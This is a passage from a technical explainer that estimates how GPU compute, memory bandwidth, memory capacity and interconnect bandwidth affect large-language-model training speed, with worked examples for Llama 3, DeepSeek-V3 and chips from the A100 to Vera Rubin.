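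We can estimate how much time this takes for one layer of a 70-billion-parameter model with the dimensions of Llama 3. The layer has 856 million parameters and represents each token by 8,192 numbers, which it expands to 28,672 internally. For a text of 8,192 tokens, the forward pass through the layer's weight matrices takes 14 trillion operations, or 14.2 milliseconds at an H100's BF16 peak. Each of the layer's two normalizations moves 268 MB in 0.08 milliseconds, so together they add about 1% to the time.

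Attention can take far longer. The layer has 64 attention heads, and each computes a score for every pair of tokens, which makes 4.3 billion scores, or 8.6 GB. A simple implementation runs three kernels (programs that each run one operation on the chip). The first computes the scores and writes them to memory. The second reads them, applies softmax, which turns them into weights that sum to one, and writes the weights back. The third reads the weights to compute the weighted averages. These four transfers of 8.6 GB add up to 34 GB of memory traffic and take 10.3 milliseconds.

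FlashAttention fuses these kernels into one. It loads a block of tokens into the small, fast memory next to the arithmetic units, computes that block's scores, and adds their contribution to a running result. Softmax needs the total over all scores, so the kernel keeps a running maximum and a running sum for each token and rescales the earlier result whenever the maximum changes. It never writes the scores to HBM, so it computes them again in the backward pass. This takes more arithmetic but much less memory traffic, and makes attention compute-limited in training.

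Fusion also helps the other operations, but less. For example, one kernel can do a residual addition and the normalization that follows it, which avoids writing the sum to memory and immediately reading it back. The table gives minimum times for the layer's forward pass on an H100, assuming every kernel runs at peak compute or full memory bandwidth.

| Operation | Separate kernels, ms | Fused kernels, ms |
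|---|---|---|
| Multiplications by weights | 14.2 | 14.2 |
| Attention between tokens | 10.3 | 1.1 |
| Activation function | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Normalizations and residual additions | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Fusion cuts the total time from about 26 to 16 milliseconds and the memory-limited share from 44% to just under 5%. The fused attention time of 1.1 milliseconds is for a kernel that skips the pairs of tokens that the attention mask excludes.

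The memory-limited share is higher in FP8 and FP4, because the multiplications by weights get faster while most of the other operations stay in BF16. For the same layer with fused kernels, the shares of the minimum time are:

| Chip | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 5% | 8% | – |
| Nvidia GB300 | 5% | 9% | 18% |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin | 3% | 11% | 16% |

Actual shares are probably higher, because the estimate leaves out conversions between formats and many small kernels don't reach full memory bandwidth. According to Nvidia, matrix multiplication takes about 70% of the training time for Llama 3 405B, so the share for that model is at most about 30%. That 30% also includes time spent waiting for other chips.

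The optimizer update is also memory-limited. The widely used Adam optimizer keeps two running averages for each parameter, normally as 32-bit numbers, alongside a 32-bit copy of the parameter. Each update reads and writes all three, reads the gradient and writes the new BF16 parameter. This moves about 30 bytes per parameter, for perhaps 15 operations. If 16 H100s share one copy of a 70-billion-parameter model, each chip updates 4.4 billion parameters and moves 131 GB, which takes 39 milliseconds.

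The update happens only once per step. With 1,024 such chips, a batch of 4 million tokens and an MFU of 40%, a step takes about 4.3 seconds, so the update adds less than 1%. With a batch of 260,000 tokens on the same chips, it would add 14%. Most large runs shorten the update further by dividing it among the copies of the model, so each chip updates only its own portion.

### Why mixture-of-experts models need larger batches

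In a mixture-of-experts model, an expert's weights are used only for the tokens sent to that expert. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts per layer, not counting one that processes every token, and sends each token to 8 of them. If the tokens spread evenly, each expert receives 8 ÷ 256, or 1/32, of the batch. An expert still needs 295 tokens to keep an H100 busy, so the whole batch needs 32 times as many:

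295 × 256 ÷ 8 = 9,440 tokens

For a B200, the threshold is about 9,000 tokens per batch. The experts' matrices are also small, which raises the threshold. DeepSeek-V3's measure 7,168 by 2,048, and with the full intensity formula the H100 needs about 360 tokens per expert, or 11,600 in the batch. Tokens are never spread quite evenly across experts, so some experts fall below the threshold even when the average is above it.

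A chip that processes 4,096 tokens at a time and holds all the experts would send only 128 tokens to each, so memory bandwidth would limit the speed of its multiplications. Expert parallelism avoids this by pooling tokens from many chips. If 64 chips with 4,096 tokens each divide the experts among them, every expert receives 8,192 tokens on average, but the chips must exchange a lot of data.

Sorting tokens by expert also takes memory bandwidth. The chips copy each token's data once for every expert that will process it, and later add up the experts' results. For DeepSeek-V3, which sends each token to eight experts, this moves at least 258 KB per token in each layer during the forward pass. An H100 takes 0.08 microseconds to move that much data, compared with about 1.2 microseconds for the layer's multiplications at peak speed. These costs partly explain why matrix multiplication takes under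 half of DeepSeek-V3's training time.

### What more memory adds

New chips often have larger as well as faster memory, and the extra capacity alone can speed up training. *GPUs for LLMs* estimates that the parameters and Adam's running averages for a 70-billion-parameter model take up 700 GB. Storing this requires at least nine H100s with 80 GB each or five H200s with 141 GB each, before counting gradients and activations.

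Activations are the intermediate results of the forward pass, which the backward pass needs. For the 70-billion-parameter model above, they take up roughly 180 GB for a single text of 8,192 tokens. If they don't fit in memory, the chips can store only each layer's input, about 11 GB in total, and rerun that layer's forward pass when the backward pass reaches it. As Kundu and colleagues note, this full recomputation doubles the time of the forward pass. The work rises from 6 to 8 operations per parameter and token, so a chip with enough memory to avoid recomputation could train up to 1.33 times as fast with the same compute and memory bandwidth. Engineers can often use selective recomputation instead, which repeats only steps that need little computation but produce a lot of data. The speedup from having more memory is then much smaller.

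More memory also lets engineers split the model over fewer chips, or process more tokens at a time. Go, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training*, found that recomputation consistently lowered efficiency when they changed nothing else. But for Mixtral 8x22B, a mixture-of-experts model, it freed enough memory to split the model in a way that kept the exchange between experts inside each server. This layout was more than twice as efficient as the best one without recomputation. The gain from extra memory can therefore be large if it allows a better layout, and close to zero if the model already fits well.

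Larger batches have limits too. Go and colleagues increased the number of texts that the chips process at a time and found that efficiency dropped sharply in layouts with many pipeline stages. Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen (2024), in *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1*, write that increasing the total batch beyond a certain size makes the model take longer to converge. A test that counts only tokens per second doesn't measure this effect.

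Extra memory may also explain part of the GB300's 18% lead over the GB200 on DeepSeek-V3. The two chips have the same memory bandwidth and FP8 peak, but the GB300 has about 50% more memory. It also has a higher power limit, which may explain some of the lead.

### The H100 against the H200

Comparing the H100 with the H200 is the best available test of how memory affects training. The Next Platform's *The First AI Benchmarks Pitting AMD Against Nvidia* reports that both use the same GPU die, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) lists a 700-watt power limit for both. The H200 has 1.43 times the memory bandwidth (4.8 against 3.35 TB/s) and 1.76 times the memory capacity. Patel and colleagues measured both at about 720 teraFLOP/s for large BF16 multiplications and 1,280 for FP8, so the faster memory did not speed up these multiplications.

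The H200's extra memory bandwidth would make it 1.43 times as fast as the H100 if every operation waited for memory, and no faster if none did. The official training results are from the June 2024 round of MLPerf, as reported by NVIDIA. The table also includes text generation results from SemiAnalysis, where speed means tokens per second per chip when each user gets the same speed.

| Workload | H200 speed ÷ H100 speed |
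|---|---|
| Large matrix multiplications | 1.0 |
| Fine-tuning Llama 2 70B, 8 chips | 1.14 |
| Training a graph neural network, 8 chips | 1.47 |
| Generating text with gpt-oss-120B | 1.07–1.11 |
| Generating text with DeepSeek R1 | 2.4–3.5 |

The fine-tuning result is the closest to language-model pretraining. Eight H100s took just over 28 minutes and eight H200s took 24.7 minutes. If memory bandwidth explained the whole gain, the H100s would have spent about 41% of their time waiting for memory. That is hard to reconcile with the 8% estimated above for an FP8 forward pass, even if the kernels fall well short of full bandwidth. If the true share was 15%, bandwidth would account for a gain of about 5%, and the rest would have to come from memory capacity or tuning.

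Memory capacity could well have mattered here. With the model's 140 GB of BF16 parameters loaded, two H100s would have only 20 GB left, while two H200s would have 142 GB. The H100s therefore probably had to split the model more widely or store less. The benchmark also uses LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains small added matrices. The chips then skip the gradients for the frozen weights, which removes about a third of the multiplications but little of the memory-limited work. For both reasons, 14% is likely too high for pretraining a dense model that fits comfortably on either chip.

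The gain for the graph neural network, a model of data points joined by links, is a few percent more than bandwidth alone could give, which is within the variation between benchmark entries. In the 2026 round of MLPerf, the results of AMD's partners differed from AMD's own by up to 6%, according to AMD's statement in MLCommons' *MLPerf Training v6.0 Results Discussion* (2026). The gain still shows that some training workloads, though not those of language models, depend almost entirely on memory.

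The two text-generation results show the effect of capacity more clearly. DeepSeek R1's 671 billion parameters take up about 671 GB in FP8, which is more than the 640 GB in a server with eight H100s but well below the 1,128 GB in one with eight H200s. The H200's lead is therefore far above 1.43. The gpt-oss-120B model stores most of its parameters in about 4 bits each and fits on a single H100. For that model, SemiAnalysis measured an H200 lead of only 7–11%.

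Go and colleagues compared the chips in multi-server training, using 64 H100s but only 32 H200s so that the two clusters had similar total memory. The H100 cluster was faster on Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. On GPT-3 175B and Mixtral 8x22B, the H200 cluster matched or beat it in some layouts, so each H200 was at least twice as fast as each H100 in those layouts. The slow links between servers, at 100 gigabits per second, favoured the smaller cluster, so this result reflects networks and memory capacity more than memory bandwidth.

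Other pairs of chips that seem to differ mainly in memory also differ in power. The benchmarking company KRAI reported in the MLCommons document that the Llama 2 fine-tuning test takes 30–35% longer on the GH200, which joins a Hopper GPU to a CPU, than on the same number of H200s. The GH200s in this test have about 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth, so the H200's 20% bandwidth advantage is too small to explain the gap. KRAI attributes the gap largely to power, since the GH200s drew about 510 watts and the H200s about 700.

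AMD's MI325X and MI300X are a similar case. Genkina reports in *Nvidia’s Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark* that the MI325X was 30% faster at fine-tuning, and names its larger memory as the main difference between the chips. Its memory bandwidth is only 13% higher, at 6 TB/s compared with 5.3, so bandwidth can explain less than half of the gain, even if the MI300X spent the whole run waiting for memory. The MI325X also has a higher power limit, 1,000 watts compared with 750, so we can't tell how much of the remaining gain came from memory capacity without a test at equal power.

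## Interconnect bandwidth: when chips wait for each other

Chips that train a model together exchange gradients and intermediate results many times per step. An exchange adds little time if the chips have other arithmetic to do while the data travels. Otherwise they wait, and engineers call this waiting time exposed communication. A new chip with twice the compute and the same links finishes its arithmetic sooner, so less arithmetic time overlaps with the exchange and the chip may spend more of each step waiting.

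The calculations below use bandwidth in one direction, not Nvidia's advertised two-way totals. The H100's NVLink provides 450 GB/s each way, from 18 links of 25 GB/s, according to *How to Think About GPUs*, another chapter of the Google DeepMind engineers' textbook. Some tools use two-way totals, including the simulator Erdil and Besiroglu (2024) describe in *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator*. It counts each byte once when a chip sends it and again when another receives it, so it takes 900 GB/s within a server and 100 GB/s between servers. Entering one-way figures would halve the simulated network's speed.

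### What each form of parallelism sends

Data and tensor parallelism both use an operation called all-reduce, in which every chip starts with its own list of numbers and ends with the sum of all the lists. Each chip collects one section of every list, adds those sections together, and sends the result to the other chips. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) shows that each of n chips must receive at least 2(n − 1)/n times the length of the list. For a large group, this is about twice the length of the list, or 4 bytes per number in BF16.

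| Parallelism | What a chip receives | Approximate bytes in BF16 | How often | Can arithmetic hide it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Summed gradients | 4 × parameters on the chip | Once per step | Yes, during the backward pass |
| Tensor | Summed partial results | 4 × tokens × model width | Four times per layer | Only with difficulty |
| Pipeline | The previous stage's output, or the next stage's gradient | 2 × tokens × model width | Once per stage in each pass | Yes, with enough small batches |
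| Expert | Tokens for its experts, or their results | 2 × tokens × model width × experts per token | Four times per mixture-of-experts layer | Yes, if other work is ready |

In data parallelism, the traffic depends on the size of the model, not the number of tokens. The backward pass produces gradients layer by layer, so the chips can exchange one layer's gradients while they compute the next layer's. In a common variant, sharded data parallelism, each chip stores only part of every layer and gathers the rest before using it. This saves memory but adds exchanges that can delay the forward pass. To avoid this delay, software fetches the next layer while the chips compute the current one.

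Communication in tensor parallelism is harder to overlap with calculation because the next calculation usually needs the sum of the chips' partial results. For example, eight H100s could split each layer of the 70-billion-parameter model from the memory calculations, whose layers are 8,192 numbers wide. For a text of 8,192 tokens, each chip's partial results take up 134 MB, and each chip receives 235 MB per all-reduce. This takes 0.52 milliseconds over NVLink. The four all-reduces per layer take 2.1 milliseconds, compared with 5.3 milliseconds for the layer's multiplications at peak speed. If communication and calculation don't overlap, the chips spend 28% of the time waiting.

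Most of the traffic between chips in a large dense training run comes from tensor parallelism. *Rail-only* (Wang, Ghobadi and colleagues, 2023) calculated the traffic for models of 146 billion to 1 trillion parameters on up to 3,072 A100s. Tensor parallelism accounted for over 75% of that traffic, all inside the eight-chip servers. In the largest model, pairs of chips in the same server exchanged about 300 GB per step, while pairs in different servers exchanged about 6 GB. A fast scale-up network and a much slower scale-out network suit this pattern.

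Pipeline parallelism sends little. At each boundary between stages, the 134 MB for the same text takes 2.7 milliseconds over a 50 GB/s link, while a stage of five layers on one H100 computes for at least 71 milliseconds in the forward pass. The main cost is the idle time, or bubble, while the pipeline fills and drains. If engineers cut the batch into m pieces, called microbatches, and send them through p stages, the idle fraction is

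(p − 1) ÷ (p − 1 + m)

With 16 stages, the bubble takes up 48% of the time for 16 microbatches and 19% for 64. Giving each chip five separate layers instead of five consecutive ones cuts the 19% to about 4%, but data then crosses the links five times as often. Another schedule fills the gaps by postponing the calculation of weight gradients. This can remove the bubble entirely, but needs roughly twice the memory. Faster links don't shrink the bubble, because it comes from the order of the work.

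Expert parallelism can send far more data. Lockwood's note *expert parallelism* works through the example of DeepSeek-V3 with BF16 data and no limit on where tokens may go. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a GPU sends 468 MB and gets 468 MB back, which corresponds to about 4,096 tokens per GPU, each sent to eight experts. Over the model's 58 such layers, the traffic is 54 GB in the forward pass and the same again in the backward pass. At 50 GB/s, 54 GB takes 1.1 seconds, while an H100 needs 0.3 seconds for the forward arithmetic at its BF16 peak. Even perfect overlap would leave the chip idle most of the time, so developers have to reduce the traffic or use faster links.

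### How many tokens hide the gradient exchange

Suppose that each chip holds a copy of a model with N parameters and processes B tokens per step. The backward pass takes 4NB operations. The all-reduce brings 4N bytes to each chip. If C is the chip's peak FLOP/s and W its usable bandwidth in bytes per second, the backward pass takes at least as long as the exchange when

4NB ÷ C ≥ 4N ÷ W

The size of the model cancels out, which leaves

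B ≥ C ÷ W

The exchange can therefore fully overlap with computation only if the number of tokens per chip exceeds peak FLOP/s divided by usable bandwidth. Sharded data parallelism has the same threshold, because gathering the parameters adds 2N bytes of communication to the forward pass, which performs 2NB operations.

Inside an eight-GPU server, an H100 needs 990 × 10^12 ÷ (450 × 10^9), or about 2,200 tokens. Between servers, each H100 has one 50 GB/s link. If every chip sends all its gradients over its own link, it needs 19,800 tokens.

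A better method combines the gradients inside each server first. The eight chips add up their gradients over NVLink, which leaves each chip with one-eighth of the server's total. Each chip then exchanges only that eighth with its counterparts in other servers, so all eight links carry different data. Together the links provide 400 GB/s, and the threshold falls to 2,475 tokens. Finally, the chips in each server share the results over NVLink.

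This figure assumes that the NVLink and InfiniBand phases overlap, with some gradients crossing between servers while others move inside them. If the phases run one after the other, Wang and colleagues' formula for such exchanges implies an average of about 226 GB/s for 1,024 H100s, which puts the threshold at about 4,400 tokens.

Usable bandwidth is also lower than the data-sheet figure. *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling*, a summary of the textbook chapter, reports that all-reduce over the H100's NVLink reaches about 370 GB/s at best, and only about 150 GB/s for a 58 MB message. At 370 GB/s, the threshold inside a server rises from 2,200 to 2,680 tokens. But the H100's best measured matrix-multiplication rate, about 795 teraFLOP/s, is also below its peak, and using that rate brings the threshold back down to 2,150. The two corrections therefore nearly cancel for large messages, but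 not for small ones. Switches that add up gradients inside the network could halve the traffic in theory, but the same summary reports a gain of about 30% in practice.

The next table applies the formula to BF16 training on several systems. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower NVLink. The between-group figures assume that each group combines its gradients first. A cluster has to meet the larger of its two thresholds.

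| System | Chips per scale-up group | Tokens per chip, within a group | Tokens per chip, between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 8 | 1,040 | 1,560 |
| H100 | 8 | 2,200 | 2,475 |
| H800 | 8 | 4,950 | 2,475 |
| B200 | 8 | 2,500 | 5,625 |
| GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 2,780 | 690 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 2,670 | 250 |

Moving from H100 servers to B200 servers more than doubles the threshold, because compute rises 2.3-fold and the links between servers stay the same. The GB200 rack avoids this because its 72 chips have 3.6 TB/s of combined bandwidth to other racks, which makes NVLink the slower part of the exchange.

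Smaller number formats raise the thresholds if the gradients stay in BF16. Multiplying in FP8 doubles the H100's thresholds, to 4,400 tokens within a server and 4,950 between servers. Vera Rubin's threshold rises from 2,670 tokens to about 11,700 because its FP8 peak is more than four times its BF16 peak. Faster arithmetic therefore doesn't help much in a run that keeps BF16 gradients unless each chip also has more tokens to process.

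### Why large clusters need several forms of parallelism

The chips in a training run split a fixed number of tokens per step. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 H100s. With 16.8 million tokens per step, each chip got 1,024 tokens, well below the threshold of 2,475. If the model had fitted on one chip and Meta had used only data parallelism, the gradient exchange would have taken 2.4 times as long as the backward pass at peak speed. The whole step would have taken 1.9 times as long as its arithmetic.

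Doubling the number of chips halves the tokens per chip, so the problem gets worse as the cluster grows. Narayanan says in lecture slides on training systems that developers have been keeping models about the same size and training them on far more tokens. They add chips to finish sooner, which leaves a smaller batch for each chip.

Larger batches would help only up to a point. The gradient from a batch is a noisy estimate of the best direction for changing the parameters, and more tokens reduce the noise. In the approximation that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use, a step with batch size b achieves 1 ÷ (1 + b₀/b) of the progress of a step with an unlimited batch, where b₀ is the critical batch size, which grows as the model improves. At b = b₀, a step makes half the maximum progress. Doubling the batch from there doubles the arithmetic but raises the progress per step by only a third.

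Splitting the model across chips avoids this limit. Llama 3 used 8-way tensor parallelism inside each server and 16 pipeline stages, so 128 chips held one copy of the model. There were 128 copies, each processing 131,072 tokens per step. Each chip exchanged only 1/128 of the gradients over its own 50 GB/s link. Computation takes at least as long as this exchange when each copy processes 19,800 tokens or more per step, and each copy had more than six times that many. However, splitting the model also requires chips to send partial results within each server and leaves them idle for part of each step (the pipeline bubble).

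Mixture-of-experts models need other forms of parallelism even more. The chips must exchange gradients for every expert, but each token requires computation in only a few, so the threshold is multiplied by the ratio of total to active parameters. For DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters and 37 billion active, it would be about 45,000 tokens per H100 with data parallelism alone. Expert parallelism lowers the threshold by storing each expert on fewer chips, but adds the heavy token traffic described above.

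### Tensor parallelism and 72-chip groups

Tensor parallelism has a limit that a larger batch can't move. A feed-forward block, which makes up most of a dense layer, multiplies B tokens by two matrices of D by F numbers. Divided over T chips, the forward pass takes 4BDF ÷ T operations per chip. The all-reduce brings each chip about 4BD bytes. The arithmetic takes at least as long as the exchange if

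T ≤ F × W ÷ C

The number of tokens and the model width D cancel, leaving only the inner width F and the chip's ratio of bandwidth to compute.

For the 70-billion-parameter model, F is 28,672, so the limit on H100s is 28,672 ÷ 2,200, or 13 chips. Llama 3's feed-forward blocks have a third matrix, which raises the limit to about 19, but links are slower in practice, which lowers it again. *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* gives about 11 and rounds down to 8, the number of chips in a server. Since this exchange is hard to overlap with computation, a layout at the limit may spend half its time communicating. Extending the layout to a second server gains little because part of the exchange then has to cross InfiniBand.

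In the formula, the limit on tensor parallelism doesn't depend on the size of the scale-up group, so a 72-chip group doesn't by itself allow 72-way tensor parallelism. The GB200 has 2.5 times the compute of the H100 but only twice the NVLink bandwidth, so the limit for this model falls slightly, from 13 chips to 10, though wider models can use more of the rack.

Expert parallelism gains much more from the large group. DeepSeek-V3's 256 experts fit on 64 chips, with four on each. If those chips are in eight-GPU servers, seven-eighths of evenly spread traffic has to leave the server, where it moves at 50 GB/s. In a 72-GPU rack, all of it can stay on NVLink at 900 GB/s. Sending the 54 GB in Lockwood's example would then take 0.06 seconds, about half as long as the GB200's forward arithmetic at its BF16 peak. On H100s, sending it would take three and a half times as long as the H100's own forward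 arithmetic.

The measured benefit is smaller than this. In Nvidia's FP8 tests of DeepSeek-V3, MFU was only two percentage points higher on GB200s than on H100s. Engineers had already found ways to shorten the exchange on H100s and overlap it with arithmetic, and the GB200's faster arithmetic left less time for that overlap. MFU was near 20% on both chips, so much of each step went to things other than arithmetic at peak speed, and faster links shorten only some of them.

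### Three scaling studies and later measurements

*Tale of Two Cs* (Pati, Aga and colleagues, 2023) gave the first detailed projections of these communication delays for future models. Using only four AMD MI210 GPUs, the researchers, from AMD and the University of Wisconsin-Madison, timed individual operations, worked out how each time would grow with model size, and added up the times for each of 198 configurations. Checked against measured operations, the method had average errors of about 15% for matrix multiplication, 11% for all-reduce and 7% for normalization.

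One study estimated that tensor-parallel exchanges would take 20–50% of training time for large models, rising to 40–75% if compute grew four times as much as network bandwidth. On the hardware of the time, gradient exchanges added little to training time because they mostly ran at the same time as arithmetic. With 4,096 tokens per model copy, they took 20–55% as long as the arithmetic they could overlap with. With the same fourfold growth in compute relative to bandwidth, they would take 80–210% as long, and chips would have to wait whenever the figure exceeded 100%.

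Hardware has since moved part of the way there. From the A100 to the GB200, BF16 compute rose 8-fold and NVLink bandwidth 3-fold, so the ratio of compute to bandwidth rose 2.7-fold. The 40–75% estimate is still a poor guide to current training because it assumes tensor parallelism over as many as 256 chips. Developers have mostly kept tensor parallelism to about 8 chips and used pipeline and expert parallelism to scale further. Pati and colleagues mention these two methods but didn't model them.

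In 2024, Fernandez and colleagues measured how cluster size affects training speed on H100s. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with sharded data parallelism and gave every chip 8,192 tokens per step. As the cluster grew from 128 to 2,048 chips, throughput per chip fell by 37%. Power per chip fell by only 6%, from 658 to 620 watts, so the idle time saved little electricity.

That drop is larger than the threshold formula predicts, since 8,192 tokens is more than three times the 2,475 that an H100 needs between servers. Usable bandwidth was lower than the formula assumes because the software gathered parameters by passing data around a ring of chips, and delays accumulated as the ring grew. An exchange takes longer than the arithmetic on 8,192 tokens only if its effective speed is below about 120 GB/s. Adding tensor parallelism shortened the rings and raised throughput on 2,048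 chips by 53%. A bad layout can therefore reduce throughput by more than a new generation of links would increase it.

Another test kept the total batch at 131,072 tokens while raising the number of chips from 16 to 256. Each chip's share fell from 8,192 tokens to 512, and MFU fell from 40% to under 15%, even with the best layout at each size. Two identical chips could therefore differ almost threefold in MFU if they were measured at different cluster sizes.

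The thresholds also fit the large drop in MFU measured between the A100 and the H100. The threshold between servers rose by 59%, from 1,560 to 2,475 tokens. From the H100 to the GB200 rack it rose by only 12%, and MFU barely changed in Nvidia's BF16 tests of Qwen3-235B. The models and software differ between these tests, so the match is weak evidence at best. Exposed communication could also explain why the number format made so little difference to the 6,144-chip run that Pedersen and colleagues followed, but other delays would have the same effect.

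Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated how large a three-month training run can get before data movement seriously reduces utilization. Their program searched for the fastest way to split models of different sizes over clusters of A100s or H100s. They defined the limit as the point where MFU falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. For dense models, they found a limit of about 2 × 10^28 operations on H100s and 3 × 10^28 on A100s. The limit is lower on the newer H100 because its compute speed increased more than its interconnect bandwidth.

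Replacing InfiniBand speeds with NVLink speeds across the whole H100 cluster raised the limit to 4 × 10^29 operations. Also cutting all delays, or latencies, tenfold raised it to 5 × 10^31. Latency sets a minimum time for an operation, however few bytes it moves. With 100 blocks, four successive multiplications per block and 9 microseconds per multiplication, a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, so a three-month run has time for about 2 billion steps. At 4 million tokens per step and 20 tokens per parameter, the largest possible run is about 2 × 10^31 operations, however many chips it uses. Latency hardly matters for ordinary comparisons, because the multiplications in the large runs of 2024 took 1 to 10 milliseconds each, far longer than 9 microseconds.

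The estimates depend strongly on how fast the critical batch size grows. The main forecast assumes that it grows with the one-sixth power of training compute. With an exponent of about one-third, which DeepSeek researchers had reported, the limit for H100s rises from 2 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^33 FLOP. The model also leaves out hardware failures and uneven traffic between experts. It is more useful for showing which limits come first than for predicting when they will arrive. The 2024 forecast that they would arrive in about three years assumed eight-chip servers.

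Newer models of this kind can predict the speed of existing systems fairly well. *RAPID-LLM* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2025) simulates each operation and the traffic on each link. Its average error was 10% over 124 cases of training and text generation on A100s and H100s. But it requires the layout as an input, which someone comparing two chips from their data sheets rarely knows.

### DeepSeek-V3 on the H800

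The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia made to comply with US export rules. The H800 has the same compute for AI training as the H100, but its NVLink bandwidth is 200 GB/s each way instead of 450 GB/s. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) report in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that about 160 GB/s of that was usable. Each chip also had a 50 GB/s InfiniBand link, of which they count 40 GB/s as usable.

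The H800's slower NVLink would slow the training of a dense model with 8-way tensor parallelism. In the 70-billion-parameter example, the four exchanges per layer would take 4.7 milliseconds on the H800 instead of 2.1 on the H100. If none of this communication overlapped with computation, the H800 would be about 26% slower than the H100.

DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism in training. Its experts' matrices have an inner width of only 2,048, so by the formula above, if they were split over even two H800s, communication would take longer than arithmetic. DeepSeek used 16 pipeline stages and spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers, which took 1,024 chips in total. Two such sets of chips shared a batch of 62.9 million tokens, or about 30,700 per chip, so the gradient exchange between them was a small part of the work.

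The exchange between experts was the main problem, and DeepSeek changed the model itself to reduce it. A token's eight experts could be on eight different servers, which would require sending its data over InfiniBand eight times. DeepSeek restricted each token to experts on at most four servers. A chip sent the token once to each of these servers, and NVLink passed it on to the right chips inside. DeepSeek also sent tokens to the experts in FP8, which halved the bytes, but returned the results in BF16 to preserve accuracy.

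Each token's data takes up 7 KB on the way out and 14 KB on the way back. At 40 GB/s, eight round trips take roughly 4.3 microseconds per token per layer, and four take 2.2. The forward pass takes about 3.2 microseconds per token per layer at the 19% MFU that Nvidia later reached on H100s, so four round trips fit within that time but eight don't. DeepSeek wrote a pipeline schedule called DualPipe to overlap the two, computing on one group of tokens while another group's data is in transit.

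The workaround used up to 20 of the chip's processing cores for communication during training. An H100 has 132 such cores, so up to about 15% of them weren't available for the model's arithmetic. The workaround also restricted the model's choice of experts, although DeepSeek tested this restriction on smaller models before adopting it.

Even with the reduced NVLink, passing tokens on within the servers takes only about 1.1 microseconds per layer, half as long as the InfiniBand transfers. An H100's faster NVLink would therefore have done little to speed up this exchange, because InfiniBand would still have been the bottleneck. DeepSeek didn't publish a matching run on H100s, so the actual difference is unknown. But scaling training speed by the NVLink ratio of 0.44 would have given an estimate that was far too low for this model, and somewhat too low even for the dense one.

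## Combining the three numbers into one predicted speed-up

From the A100 to the H100, peak BF16 compute rose 3.17-fold, memory bandwidth 1.64-fold and NVLink bandwidth 1.5-fold. To turn these ratios into one speed-up, a forecaster needs to know how much time a training step on the old chip spends on arithmetic, memory traffic and communication, and how much these overlap.

### Three candidate rules

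Let Tc, Tm and Tn be the times a step needs for compute, memory traffic and the network. If the chip does all three at once, the longest of them sets the step time:

step time = the largest of Tc, Tm and Tn

This is the roofline model applied to a whole step. *Layered gradient accumulation and modular pipeline parallelism* (2021) includes the network in the model because computation and communication mostly use separate parts of the hardware. The paper acknowledges that overlapping the two adds a small overhead, but ignores it.

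If nothing overlaps, the times add up:

step time = Tc + Tm + Tn

*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) uses a sum of this kind from imec, with terms for compute, bytes sent over the network and network latency. The latency term is negligible in training, and there is no separate term for memory traffic.

The choice of rule can change the prediction a lot. *The Extended Roofline*, an online chapter that adds the network to the roofline, gives the example of 256 GPUs that each compute for 100 milliseconds per step and exchange gradients for 200 milliseconds. The step takes 300 milliseconds with no overlap and 200 with perfect overlap. Doubling the link speed would make training 1.5 times as fast without overlap and 2 times as fast with perfect overlap. Doubling the compute speed instead would make training 1.2 times as fast without overlap and no faster with perfect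 overlap.

Real step times fall between these extremes. How To Scale Your Model points out that the sum of two times is at most twice the larger one, so the two rules' estimates of a step's length differ by at most a factor of 2. With three component times, they differ by at most a factor of 3.

A weighted geometric mean avoids step times altogether. It raises each specification ratio r to a weight w and multiplies the results:

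index = rc^wc × rm^wm × rn^wn, where the weights sum to 1

This is convenient for ranking many chips because it needs no old chip as a baseline. But it's only an index and doesn't describe how a chip spends its time.

### Deriving the additive rule

Suppose a step on the old chip spends a fraction fc of its time on compute, fm on memory and fn on the network, with nothing overlapping. The three time shares sum to 1. The new chip performs the same operations and moves the same bytes, and it reaches the same fraction of each data-sheet figure as the old chip did. Its compute time is then shorter by the factor rc, its memory time by rm and its network time by rn. The new step time, as a fraction of the old one, is fc/rc + fm/rm + fn/rn, and therefore

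speed-up = 1 ÷ (fc/rc + fm/rm + fn/rn)

This is a weighted harmonic mean of the ratios. The formula above for the gain from FP8 is the special case in which only matrix multiplication gets faster.

The speed-up always lies between the smallest and largest ratios. Because the shares sum to 1, if every ratio equaled the largest, the sum in brackets would be 1 ÷ the largest ratio and the speed-up would equal that ratio. Replacing any of them with a smaller ratio increases the sum and lowers the speed-up. Likewise, the speed-up can't fall below the smallest ratio.

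A speed-up above the largest ratio therefore suggests that something else changed. Memory capacity was the other change behind the H200's large lead at generating text with DeepSeek R1. Kundu and colleagues projected a speed-up of about 35 from the A100 to the B200 for GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model. That exceeds even the ratio of the B200's FP4 peak to the A100's BF16 peak, which is 29, but the projected systems also differed in their networks and batch sizes.

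Some delays don't shrink when any of the three specifications improves. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* report that GPU memory bandwidth increases roughly 2–3 times per generation, but memory latency hasn't improved at all. Latency matters less for training, which moves data in large blocks, than for generating text. Any fixed delay enters the formula as another share with a ratio of 1. Pipeline idle time, however, is a fixed fraction of the step for a given layout, so it shrinks along with everything else.

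### The A100 and the H100

The ratio of 1.64 for memory comes from the A100's unrounded bandwidth of 2.039 TB/s, as listed in *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025).

In this example, compute takes 60% of the step time, memory 20% and the network 20%. These shares are round numbers chosen for illustration, not measurements. The table is based on a step that takes 100 milliseconds on the A100.

| Resource | Time on the A100, ms | Ratio | Time on the H100, ms | Share of the H100's step |
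|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 60 | 3.17 | 18.9 | 43% |
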